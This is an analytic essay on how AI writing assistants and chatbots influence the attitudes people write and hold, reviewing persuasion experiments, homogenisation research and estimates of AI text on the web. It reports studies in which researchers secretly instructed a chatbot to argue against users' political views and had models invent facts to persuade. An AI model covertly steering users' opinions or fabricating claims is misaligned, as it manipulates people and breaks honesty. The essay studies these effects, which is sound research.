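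Mor Naaman, who worked on all three projects, told Science News that he consults AI only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he knows "the seed" of an idea is his. This should help if the reactive account is right, because he judges each suggestion against a view he has already formed.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive?

The suggestions in these experiments included arguments as well as attitudes. When one participant typed "In my view," the model's suggested continuation was that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Writers who change their minds may be persuaded by the argument rather than by the attitude alone.

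Research on conversation supports the possibility that people come to hold the stance of a text. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss a political issue with one of 19 models, each instructed to argue for a particular position. The researchers gave each model one of eight strategies, chosen at random. Participants rated their agreement with the position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

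A model told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.34 points, and one told to provide facts and evidence moved it by 10.60. The simple instruction did better than moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader invites people to talk about their experiences. Information about the user, such as age and party, added less than half a point on average.

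Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points of additional persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness across all the conditions tested. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4. That combination made 22.1 claims per conversation, compared with an average of 5.6. At 0.30 points each, the 16.5 extra claims would account for about 5 of the 6.5 extra points.

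Later experiments also suggest that volume matters. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models with debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The models moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and wrote 294 words per reply compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited a model to about 50 words and to human writing speed, it only tied with coached debaters. However, these limits left the model less room for everything, including any praise or reassurance.

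This is the best evidence for the rival view that information persuades people and stance has little effect. If stance mattered more than information, we would expect an appeal to listeners' values to persuade them more than many statistics would.

But none of these experiments varied the stance while keeping the claims fixed. A model that produces 20 claims in a few minutes also sounds expert and very sure of itself, and the results on accuracy suggest that this impression may matter. Asking one version of GPT-4o for information made it more persuasive, even though the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. Deliberately inventing facts did not make a model any more persuasive, so people seem to have responded to whatever it presented as fact, whether or not it was true. Most of them could not check the claims during the chat, so they probably relied in part on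 how knowledgeable the model seemed, and confident wording makes a model seem more knowledgeable. A fairer test of stance would give two groups the same 20 claims, worded firmly for one and tentatively for the other.

### Is choosing facts a way of taking a stance?

A model instructed to defend a policy will mention few of the facts against it, like the accident report that leaves out the broken street light. Bhat and colleagues compare the assistant's influence to agenda-setting, the idea from news research that newspapers affect which subjects people think about, even when they don't change what people conclude. On this view, the facts in Hackenburg's study conveyed a stance because a model picked them to favour one side.

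The selection of facts can convey a stance, since a reader who knows the subject can tell which side a one-sided list favours. But every text leaves things out. If all selection counts as stance, then any influence that facts have is also an influence of stance, and no experiment could support the view that facts rather than stance influence readers.

A writer's choice of facts can express a stance, but it seems to reach the reader as information. Someone persuaded by a one-sided list should move back at least part of the way on hearing the missing facts, while someone who has picked up contempt for a group of people, or enthusiasm for a product, may keep it. Researchers could measure how much of a shift remains after such a correction.

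The distinction also limits how far the results on political chatbots apply to practical prose. The three notices about the water valve contain the same facts, so facts can't explain any difference in how they make residents feel about the repair. Stance may matter more in a notice, where there is nothing to argue about, than in an argument about immigration, where information may dominate. Whether the notices would change anyone's feelings at all is unknown.

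### Eight weeks with a persuasive assistant

Sceptics can fairly object that the co-writing experiments created the bias they measured. Jakesch and colleagues found that instructing the model to favour an assigned position was not enough, because it followed the participant's opinion whenever the participant argued strongly for the other side. They had to insert a reminder of the position just before the participant's latest sentence. An ordinary autocomplete tool might therefore reinforce people's existing views more often than it changes them.

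Participants were also paid to write for a few minutes on a topic they had not chosen, and some probably accepted suggestions to finish sooner. But haste can't fully explain the change in their essays, since people who took four to six minutes still leaned towards the model's side. Few participants seem to have been trying to please the researchers, as only about 14 per cent guessed that the experiment might concern the assistant's effect on their opinions.

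Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion during more ordinary chatbot use. They built a chatbot service with web search and a phone app, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of getting used to the service, 3,160 people entered the experiment. The researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other participants kept the normal version for all eight weeks, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

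| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support in an imagined vote | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical number of words in sentences naming the policy | 54 per conversation | 212 |
| Increase in ratings of the chatbot as "trying to persuade", in standard deviations | 0.13 | 1.55 |

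The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero, partly because the chatbot rarely had an opening to bring up basic income. It did so in only 3.4 per cent of the group's conversations, and 40 per cent of the group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added an economic news story and suggested economic topics to everyone.

Rarity does not explain everything, though. The secret instructions raised the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the instructions affected only those people, the average effect on them was

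0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

which is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats offered many openings also moved no more than people whose chats offered few. They had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78, so this is a weak test of whether repeated exposure adds up, but it gives the idea no support.

These results are a strong reason not to apply the large effects from survey experiments directly to everyday chatbot use. They are weaker evidence about co-writing. A chatbot has no opportunity to promote an economic policy until someone mentions the economy, whereas a person who starts an essay about basic income has already raised the subject. A model can also make a landlord's letter sound cold without any such opportunity, because the letter will express some attitude to the tenant anyway. The experiment measured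 the covert promotion of one policy, and a separate experiment would be needed to test whether people slowly absorb everyday attitudes.

The effects of conversation can last for weeks, but they seem to shrink. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. Velez and colleagues ran a smaller test in which they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that favoured it. Opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and the effect was 0.101 three weeks later.

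Two smaller studies had different results on whether the effects last. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports effects after about two weeks, but with only 47 people at the follow-up. *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (2026) reports no statistically significant effect on how people saw refugees after the same interval, based on 521 follow-up responses. The second study's design made a modest effect hard to detect, so its result doesn't show that the effect had disappeared.

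Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured only the short-term effects of co-writing. Evidence on long-term effects is scarce for every kind of use. According to *Long-term Measurements* (2026), controlled trials of how people interact with AI typically last weeks, and field studies that follow whole populations cannot establish causes.

### Are readers on their guard?

The weak covert effect is consistent with evidence collected by the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier that most attempts at mass persuasion fail. Dan Sperber and colleagues had earlier proposed that people have "epistemic vigilance", mental processes that check a message for reasons to doubt it while people are understanding it. Listeners consider whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning, whether the speaker hesitates, and whether the message fits what they already know. Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*,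 summarises this work and argues that language models may get past these defences without deceiving anyone.

Vigilant people look for signs of trouble, and when they find none, they provisionally accept what they hear. Maynard thinks models give off few such signs. A person who speaks fluently about pensions has usually studied them, but a model is equally fluent when it is wrong. Friendly attention takes time and effort from a person, so it is some evidence of good will, but it takes almost none from a model. Models also have no visible stake in the outcome, unlike a salesman on commission. Maynard calls these features "honest non-signals". The model really has them, but we can't infer from them what we would infer about a person.

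Some of Bhat's interviews fit this description well. One participant thought the suggestions sounded like someone "learned or knowledgeable in the topic", came to trust them, and started accepting them without reading to the end. In the 2023 experiment, only 15 per cent of the people whose opinion the model contradicted said it lacked expertise.

As an explanation of why models persuade, however, the hypothesis doesn't fit the experimental results well. Maynard introduces it with the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which he says show that AI messages change attitudes more than human-written ones, but those experiments compared conversations with a model to messages that a model had written. The later experiments did include human persuaders, and in those the model lost its advantage over coached debaters when it had to write briefly and slowly, even though it was just as fluent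 and had no more of a stake than before.

Noticing an attempt at persuasion also doesn't seem to offer much protection. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, people could plainly tell that the open conversation was trying to persuade them, yet it shifted their views ten times as much as the covert version did. The people whom Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned about the bias also shifted their views. Readers may have been vigilant and found the arguments good, which would again support the view that information accounts for most of the persuasion.

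The hypothesis is more plausible for text that makes no argument. A resident who reads that the water will be off for "just four hours" has no claim to dispute and little reason to look for a motive. Maynard accepts that people learn much of their vigilance, as they learned to distrust advertising, so readers may in time become warier of smooth, friendly prose. In the field experiment, the group with the covert chatbot already rated it as slightly more biased than the control group rated theirs, and they were less willing to recommend it to a friend.

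## What happens when millions of people write with a few models?

A model's slight influence on one writer hardly matters, but the same influence on millions of writers could change which attitudes people come across and treat as normal. Whether that happens depends on how many people write with models, how much the models influence each of them, and whether the models influence them in the same direction.

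### How much text do models write?

Nobody records which texts people wrote with a model, so researchers have to estimate it from the texts themselves. One method uses a detector, a program that tries to tell AI-generated prose from human prose. Suppose a detector flags a share *s* of the pages that contain AI text and, by mistake, a share *e* of the pages that don't. If *a* is the true share of pages with AI text, the detector flags a share

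*f* = *sa* + *e*(1 − *a*)

of all pages, so *a* = (*f* − *e*)/(*s* − *e*). If it catches 80 per cent of AI pages, wrongly flags 2 per cent of human ones and flags 20 per cent overall, the true share is about 23 per cent.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate version of this correction, with error rates that vary by language, type of site and page length. Its sample is 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that developers also use to train models. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, uses a detector on English-language pages from the same archive. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) covers only newly published websites. Other detector studies cover particular kinds of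 writing, including *AI use in American newspapers* and *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026), which covers applications to a master's programme in public policy.

The second method counts words that models overuse. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, projected how many papers would have contained each of these words if the trends before 2023 had continued. In December 2025, 50 per cent of abstracts contained the word "these", against a projected 33 per cent. Even if every AI-assisted abstract contained it, at least

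(0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.25

of the abstracts must have had AI help. Searching for any word from a long list gives a higher and more accurate figure, because an AI-assisted paper is almost certain to contain at least one of them. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) applies the same method to Korean.

| Texts | Share with AI writing or editing | Date | Source |
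|---|---|---|---|
| Webpages in all languages | 24% | August 2026 | Visokay and colleagues |
| English webpages of any age | 10% | July 2026 | Bestvater and colleagues |
| English webpages published since ChatGPT's release | Over a third | July 2026 | Bestvater and colleagues |
| Newly published English websites | 35% | Mid-2025 | Dolezal and colleagues |
| Biomedical papers | 89% | December 2025 | Holzwarth and colleagues |
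| Korean journal abstracts | 72% | 2026 | *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* |
| Applicants with at least one mainly AI-written essay | 56% | 2025 | Isley and colleagues |

The web estimates depend heavily on method. Visokay and colleagues put the share of English-only pages with AI text at 33 per cent, more than three times Pew's figure for nearly the same date. Pew counted only pages with significant signs of AI authorship and did not correct for the detector's mistakes. These differences probably explain much of the gap. AI text is most common on sites that few others link to, such as those of small businesses. It appears on 27.5 per cent of pages in the least connected group and 11.6 per cent in the most connected, so a count of pages may overstate how much of it people read.

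These figures count texts that contain any AI wording, so one edited paragraph can be enough for a paper to count as AI-assisted. But authors seem to use models most in the kinds of writing where stance is most important. Holzwarth and colleagues compared passages of equal length and estimated AI help in 68 per cent of those from Discussion sections, where authors interpret their results, and 32 per cent of those from Methods sections. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that opinion pieces in three leading newspapers were 6.4 times as likely to contain AI text as news articles in the same newspapers.

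Writers have incentives both to use AI and to avoid it. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, compared LinkedIn posts by the same author. A post that scored 0.1 higher for AI writing, on a scale from 0 to 1, drew 1.5 per cent more reactions and comments, largely because such posts were longer and had fewer links. In admissions, Isley and colleagues estimate that each AI-written essay lowered an applicant's chance of a place by 1.5 percentage points. Applicants still used AI more every year, although the programme prohibited it.

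### A small model of many writers

A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates what shared assistance could do to a population. Writers place a four-hour water outage on a scale from trivial to serious. Their positions have an average of μ and a variance of σ², which measures how widely they spread. A share *p* of the writers use a language model whose position is *m*, and each of them moves a fraction *w* of the way towards it, from *x* to (1 − *w*)*x* + *wm*. The other writers' positions don't change.

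The average position then shifts by *pw*(*m* − μ), and the new variance is

(1 − *p*)σ² + *p*(1 − *w*)²σ² + *p*(1 − *p*)*w*²(*m* − μ)²

The first term is the spread that people who write alone contribute. The second is the spread that users contribute, which is smaller because the model has drawn them closer together. The third comes from the gap between the two groups, since only the users have moved. Suppose half the writers use the model, each user moves a fifth of the way toward it, σ is 1 and the model sits 1 unit above the average. The average then rises by 0.1, and the variance falls from 1 to 0.50 + 0.32 + 0.01 = 0.83.

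With these values of *p* and *w*, a single model would have to be more than four standard deviations from the average writer before the gap between the groups outweighed the narrowing. Several models can reverse the fall much more easily if people choose the one that suits them. In the table, half the writers use a model, *w* is still 0.2, and positions follow a bell curve centered on 0.

| What the users write with | Average position | Variance |
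|---|---|---|
| One model at 1 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| Two models at −2 and 2, chosen at random | 0 | 0.90 |
| Two models at −2 and 2, each writer choosing the nearer | 0 | 1.16 |

The same two models narrow the range of views when people choose between them without knowing their views, and widen it when people choose the one they agree with. A single very agreeable model could also widen the range if it pushed each user further in the direction they already leaned. The models in Röttger and colleagues' tests resembled one another on most issues, which is closer to the first row of the table. Those in the Swedish election study differed more, so the real situation may be moving toward the lower rows.

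The formula applies to both what people write and what they believe, though *w* is probably much larger for writing. It leaves out how writers influence one another by reading each other's texts.

### Are texts becoming more alike?

In *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) review evidence that models narrow the variety of language, perspectives and reasoning, an effect researchers call homogenisation. They describe a loop in which models favour common phrasing and mainstream views, users absorb them, and the users' writing becomes training data for later models. A model asked to speak for a social group often gives the group's average opinion and misses the disagreement among its members.

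Sourati and colleagues partly blame next-word prediction, which they think smooths out whatever is unusual. But pretraining rewards a model for keeping the full mixture of phrasings, so much of the narrowing must come later. The review cites evidence that training on raters' preferences reduces variety, and the settings that a company uses to generate text can do so too. Mwesigwa (2025), in *Against 'softmaxing' culture*, names the problem after softmax, the function that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities. At its standard setting softmax leaves the learned mixture alone. Take the earlier case in which "any inconvenience" follows "we regret" 70 per cent of the time and something else follows 30 per cent of the time. Halving a setting called the temperature squares both probabilities before rescaling them, and "any inconvenience" then appears

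0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 84 per cent of the time.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that a single model repeats itself on open-ended requests and that different models give similar answers. One of its main examples is the prompt "Write a metaphor involving time", for which it reports that the answers fell into two clusters. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues examined the answers in several ways and did not find the two clusters. They also object that the original comparison was with answers to unrelated prompts, since two metaphors about time have something in common whoever writes them. Some similarity remains after allowing for this, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real. A useful next step would be to compare the models with an equal number of people answering the same prompt.

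Dolezal and colleagues tested six popular beliefs about AI text on the web and found support for two. Pages with AI text were more alike in meaning than other pages (average similarity of 0.070 versus 0.053), and they scored about twice as high for positive sentiment. Writing styles did not become significantly more alike, although 83 per cent of Americans surveyed thought they had.

The cheerfulness may partly reflect who uses AI rather than a shift in stance. Companies may use models mainly for marketing pages, which would have been cheerful anyway. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing posts by the same author, and found that those with more AI writing were very slightly less positive. The posts were from LinkedIn, where people already write cheerfully, so the result might not hold elsewhere.

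The longest record comes from science. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. About a thousand words changed in frequency after 2022, but the variety of vocabulary and topics mostly followed earlier trends. Topics in the health and life sciences at first seemed to converge sharply after ChatGPT's release. But software that measures similarity counts shared stock phrases as well as shared opinions, and most of the convergence disappeared when the researchers removed 105 such phrases, from text like licence notices and statements of who did what.

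Variety can also increase, as *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025) found in journalism. The paper also gives some support to the similarity scores that this research relies on, since Danish readers' judgments of which news snippets were alike tended to match the software's scores.

### Borrowing a word and borrowing a stance

Models may change how people write and speak even when they aren't using one. Holzwarth and colleagues cite Yakura and co-authors (2024), who found evidence that words ChatGPT uses especially often, such as "delve", had become more common in speech. This would be a problem for the word-counting method, because text by someone who has picked up these words looks like text written with a model. Holzwarth and colleagues expect the effect to be small and slow compared with direct AI editing.

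Someone who says "delve" instead of "look into" has borrowed a word but hardly a stance, since neither expression conveys much about the speaker's attitude. But other words that models use often do express a judgment, such as "crucial", "pivotal", "valuable" and "vibrant", which are all on Pew's list of AI-typical vocabulary. On webpages published since ChatGPT's release, the frequency of words on the list rose from 12 to 26 per 10,000 words between early 2023 and early 2026.

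Bekkerman and colleagues found that "underscore" became more frequent in papers and "show" less frequent. The two words can carry different stances. "The results show a need for more nurses" presents the need as a finding, whereas "the results underscore the need for more nurses" treats it as something the reader already accepts. A writer who replaces "show" with "underscore" out of habit also changes the sentence's stance toward its readers.

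Fashions in words can also reverse. "Delve" peaked in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025, which Bekkerman and colleagues attribute to changes in the models and to growing public awareness of AI prose. People can avoid a word once others start to mock it. They are less likely to notice that they have begun calling more things crucial, because that word was already common. Researchers could test whether people have adopted the attitude along with the word by asking them to rank the things they call crucial against other things, and checking whether the rankings change as their vocabulary does.

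### Chains of rewriting

A text may pass through several models before anyone acts on it. A manager has one write a notice, the residents' association has another summarise it for a newsletter, and a resident has a third translate the newsletter. If each model moves the text a fifth of the remaining distance towards the same position, about half the original distance (0.8³) is left after all three. After ten rewrites only 11 per cent remains, and two notices that began with opposite attitudes would read much the same.

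According to *The dynamics of cultural systems* (Jansson, 2026), the anthropologist Dan Sperber's cultural attraction theory emphasises how people transform what they pass on. They reconstruct a story instead of copying it, and their reconstructions tend towards certain forms, called attractors. Many people can then end up with similar versions without copying one another exactly.

Researchers have used a version of the telephone game to look for attractors in language models. Perez and co-authors (2024) had a model rewrite a text, passed the result to another copy of the model, and tracked properties such as positivity and toxicity along the chain. The texts moved more strongly towards an attractor when the instructions were open-ended than when the model was told to rephrase. This suggests that a model has more influence over a notice's stance when a manager asks for a new notice "based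 on" last year's than when the manager asks for last year's in plainer words.

An attractor need not be bland. In chains that Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) ran with an early version of ChatGPT, the model favoured the same kinds of content that people favour in such experiments, including threats, bad news and details that fit gender stereotypes. Outside these experiments, people also intervene in the chains. A resident who knows the lift broke down twice last winter may put her anger back into the text after a model has taken it out.

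### Can attitudes become locked in?

Qiu et al. (2025) propose a "lock-in hypothesis", in which models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to users, and then learn from text those users wrote under the models' influence. Over many rounds, beliefs could become entrenched, including false ones. The researchers reproduced this loop in simulations. They also found lasting drops in the diversity of real ChatGPT conversations after new versions came out, which fits the hypothesis, but the new versions may also have attracted different users or tasks.

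In a simple calculation, lock-in depends mostly on whether people adopt the stances they write. Suppose a company retrains its model each year to match the average stance in that year's writing, and half the writers move a fifth of the way towards it. The average stays the same, but the variance falls to 82% of its original value. If people come to hold the stances they wrote, each year starts from a narrower range, and after five years the variance is down to 37% (0.82⁵). If they return to their own views whenever they start a new text, it stays at 82%. The best field experiment on everyday chatbot use found almost no change in political opinions. New events also give people fresh reasons to disagree, which the calculation ignores.

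Older technologies became locked in for another reason. Jansson's examples include the QWERTY keyboard and railway gauges, which are hard to replace because typists and trains depend on them. The attitude in a person's writing depends less on what other people use. For example, a landlord who has sent cold letters for ten years can send a warm one tomorrow, and the tenants can still read it.

The training loop is also weaker than it sounds. Dolezal and colleagues expect AI text on the web to affect pretraining but mostly not post-training, because developers tend to produce new data for that stage. Post-training can shift a model's stance a great deal, so a company that dislikes the stance its model has absorbed from the web has a way to change it.

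### Gramsci and the automation of common sense

In *Gramsci's Nightmare*, Zuckerman (2025) worries less about variety itself than about whose attitudes become the common ones. Antonio Gramsci, an Italian communist whom Mussolini's government imprisoned, asked why labour protests had led to revolution in Russia but to fascism in Italy. He concluded that Italian capitalism depended on culture as well as force and money, because schools, newspapers and the church taught people to see the existing order as common sense. He called this cultural hegemony and thought that changing it would take long, patient work on the culture itself.

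Zuckerman argues that language models automate this reinforcement. They learn mainly from people who wrote a lot online, who tend to be Western, educated and comparatively rich, and they present those people's values as common sense. When a Kashmiri colleague of his asks ChatGPT for story openings, it does well with a young man in London or Paris, but for Srinagar it supplies generic details of a poor country. The stance is an outsider's, which a reader who has never been to the city would not notice.

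In terms of the small model, Zuckerman is concerned with the position *m*, while research on homogenisation is mostly about the variance. The position can change without the variance changing. A population could keep arguing as vigorously as ever while its whole range of opinions shifted towards what one group considers reasonable, and most studies of diversity would miss that shift.

Later evidence has weakened Zuckerman's claim that models' values are extremely hard to change. He pointed out in November 2025 that Elon Musk's engineers had to rewrite Grok's instructions because they could not otherwise make it agree with Musk. Since then, Graham and colleagues have shifted a model's politics with a small set of training answers, and a later Grok took the conservative side on several Swedish issues. These findings make permanent lock-in less likely, but they also strengthen Zuckerman's point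 that the owners of these systems have great power over how people see the world.

### Can models widen the range?

As a remedy, Zuckerman proposes that communities build models from their own material. He describes Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation in New Zealand that persuaded 2,500 people to record 300 hours of speech in ten days, partly by holding a contest between canoe racing teams. The recordings became the basis of a system that transcribes Māori. There are probably too few recordings to train a large language model with current methods, but Zuckerman hopes that community models will eventually exist alongside the commercial ones.

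In *A more interesting upside of AI*, Underwood makes a more general case for optimism. Writing let people step back from speech, examine it and build new forms such as the scientific paper and the index. He thinks models could let people do the same with genres, habits of thought and dispositions. Midjourney, an image generator, already lets users define a visual style by choosing between pairs of pictures, and then apply more or less of it. If something similar worked for text, a manager writing a notice could compare versions ranging from brisk to apologetic and choose the tone she wanted. Underwood accepts that people will also use models as ideological weapons, but argues that readers can at least question these models and compare them with others.

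Comparing cultures in this way requires models that each represent a particular culture. *Quantifying Culture from Embeddings to Generation*, by Nelson and Einhorn, explains that sociologists used to train small models on a single body of text, such as narratives from the nineteenth-century American South, and study the outlook it contained. Today's large models mix so many outlooks that the result matches nobody's. Nelson and Einhorn discuss two ways to recover a particular outlook.

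Researchers can steer a large model toward a simple concept by strengthening the internal features linked to it. Nelson and Einhorn made a model write about everything from a cat's point of view, but at a stronger setting it produced nonsense. The outlook of a suffragist or a factory worker is much more complicated, and nobody has yet shown that steering can recover one faithfully. The alternative is to train a model only on texts from one period or community. Talkie-1930 was trained on texts up to 1930, but in early tests it often sounded more like the late nineteenth century. Both kinds of model are difficult to check, because no one from 1930 is available to judge whether they sound right and people in 1930 disagreed with each other.

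Ordinary users can take the simpler step of asking the model for what they want. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably made models' answers more varied, and earlier tests showed that models usually argue for whichever side the user names. In the small model, a person who states her own position moves *m* to that position, which removes the pull. How much this helps depends on how many people ask, and someone with no clear view of how a letter should sound can't tell the model how to write it.

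In 2026, more people also began to argue that it may be good for chatbots to pull many people's opinions in the same direction, because they draw them towards expert or moderate views. Zuckerman mentions a test that gives this argument some support. Five models, including Grok, judged pairs of contradictory claims, such as whether the earth is 6,000 or billions of years old. They agreed on almost all of them and generally sided with scientific opinion. If fewer people believed that the earth is 6,000 years old, opinion would be less varied, but nothing of value would be lost.

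The argument is weaker for stances, because experts can settle a factual question such as the age of the earth but not how apologetic a landlord should sound. Models also aren't reliably moderate. Röttger and colleagues found that on some issues they were more extreme than the voters of either major American party.

### What is the right baseline?

Practical writing was formulaic long before ChatGPT, though many comparisons implicitly treat writing without AI as free self-expression. Bekkerman and colleagues found that the share of computer science papers following a common five-section order rose from 25 to 55 per cent between 2015 and 2025, and that the rise began well before 2022. If we compared only the first and last years, we might credit models with a change that authors and journals were already making.

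Whether a language model makes a person's letter more like other people's depends on what she would have done without it. It probably does if she would have written the letter herself, but it may do the opposite if she would have copied a standard letter. Copying a standard letter amounts to setting *w* to 1, since everyone who uses it sends the same stance. When half the writers use a standard letter whose stance is 1 unit above the average, the variance is 0.75. If those writers switch to a language model at the same position, with *w* at 0.2, the variance rises to 0.83.

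Earlier technologies also show that standard texts can lead to more disagreement, depending on how people use them. Printing produced identical copies of the Bible in ordinary people's languages, and Jansson describes how this helped bring about the Reformation, in which readers challenged the church's authority over doctrine.

Broadcasting is perhaps the closest comparison, because a few companies supplied wording and attitudes to millions. But its audience knew who was speaking, and critics could quote a broadcast that everyone had heard. A model's drafts reach readers separately and under other people's names. In the newspaper study, researchers checked flagged articles by hand and found no disclosure of AI use in 96.5 per cent of them. A council that receives 50 similar letters about a new road may mistake them for 50 independent judgements, when the writers share a worry about traffic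 and a model supplied the tone.
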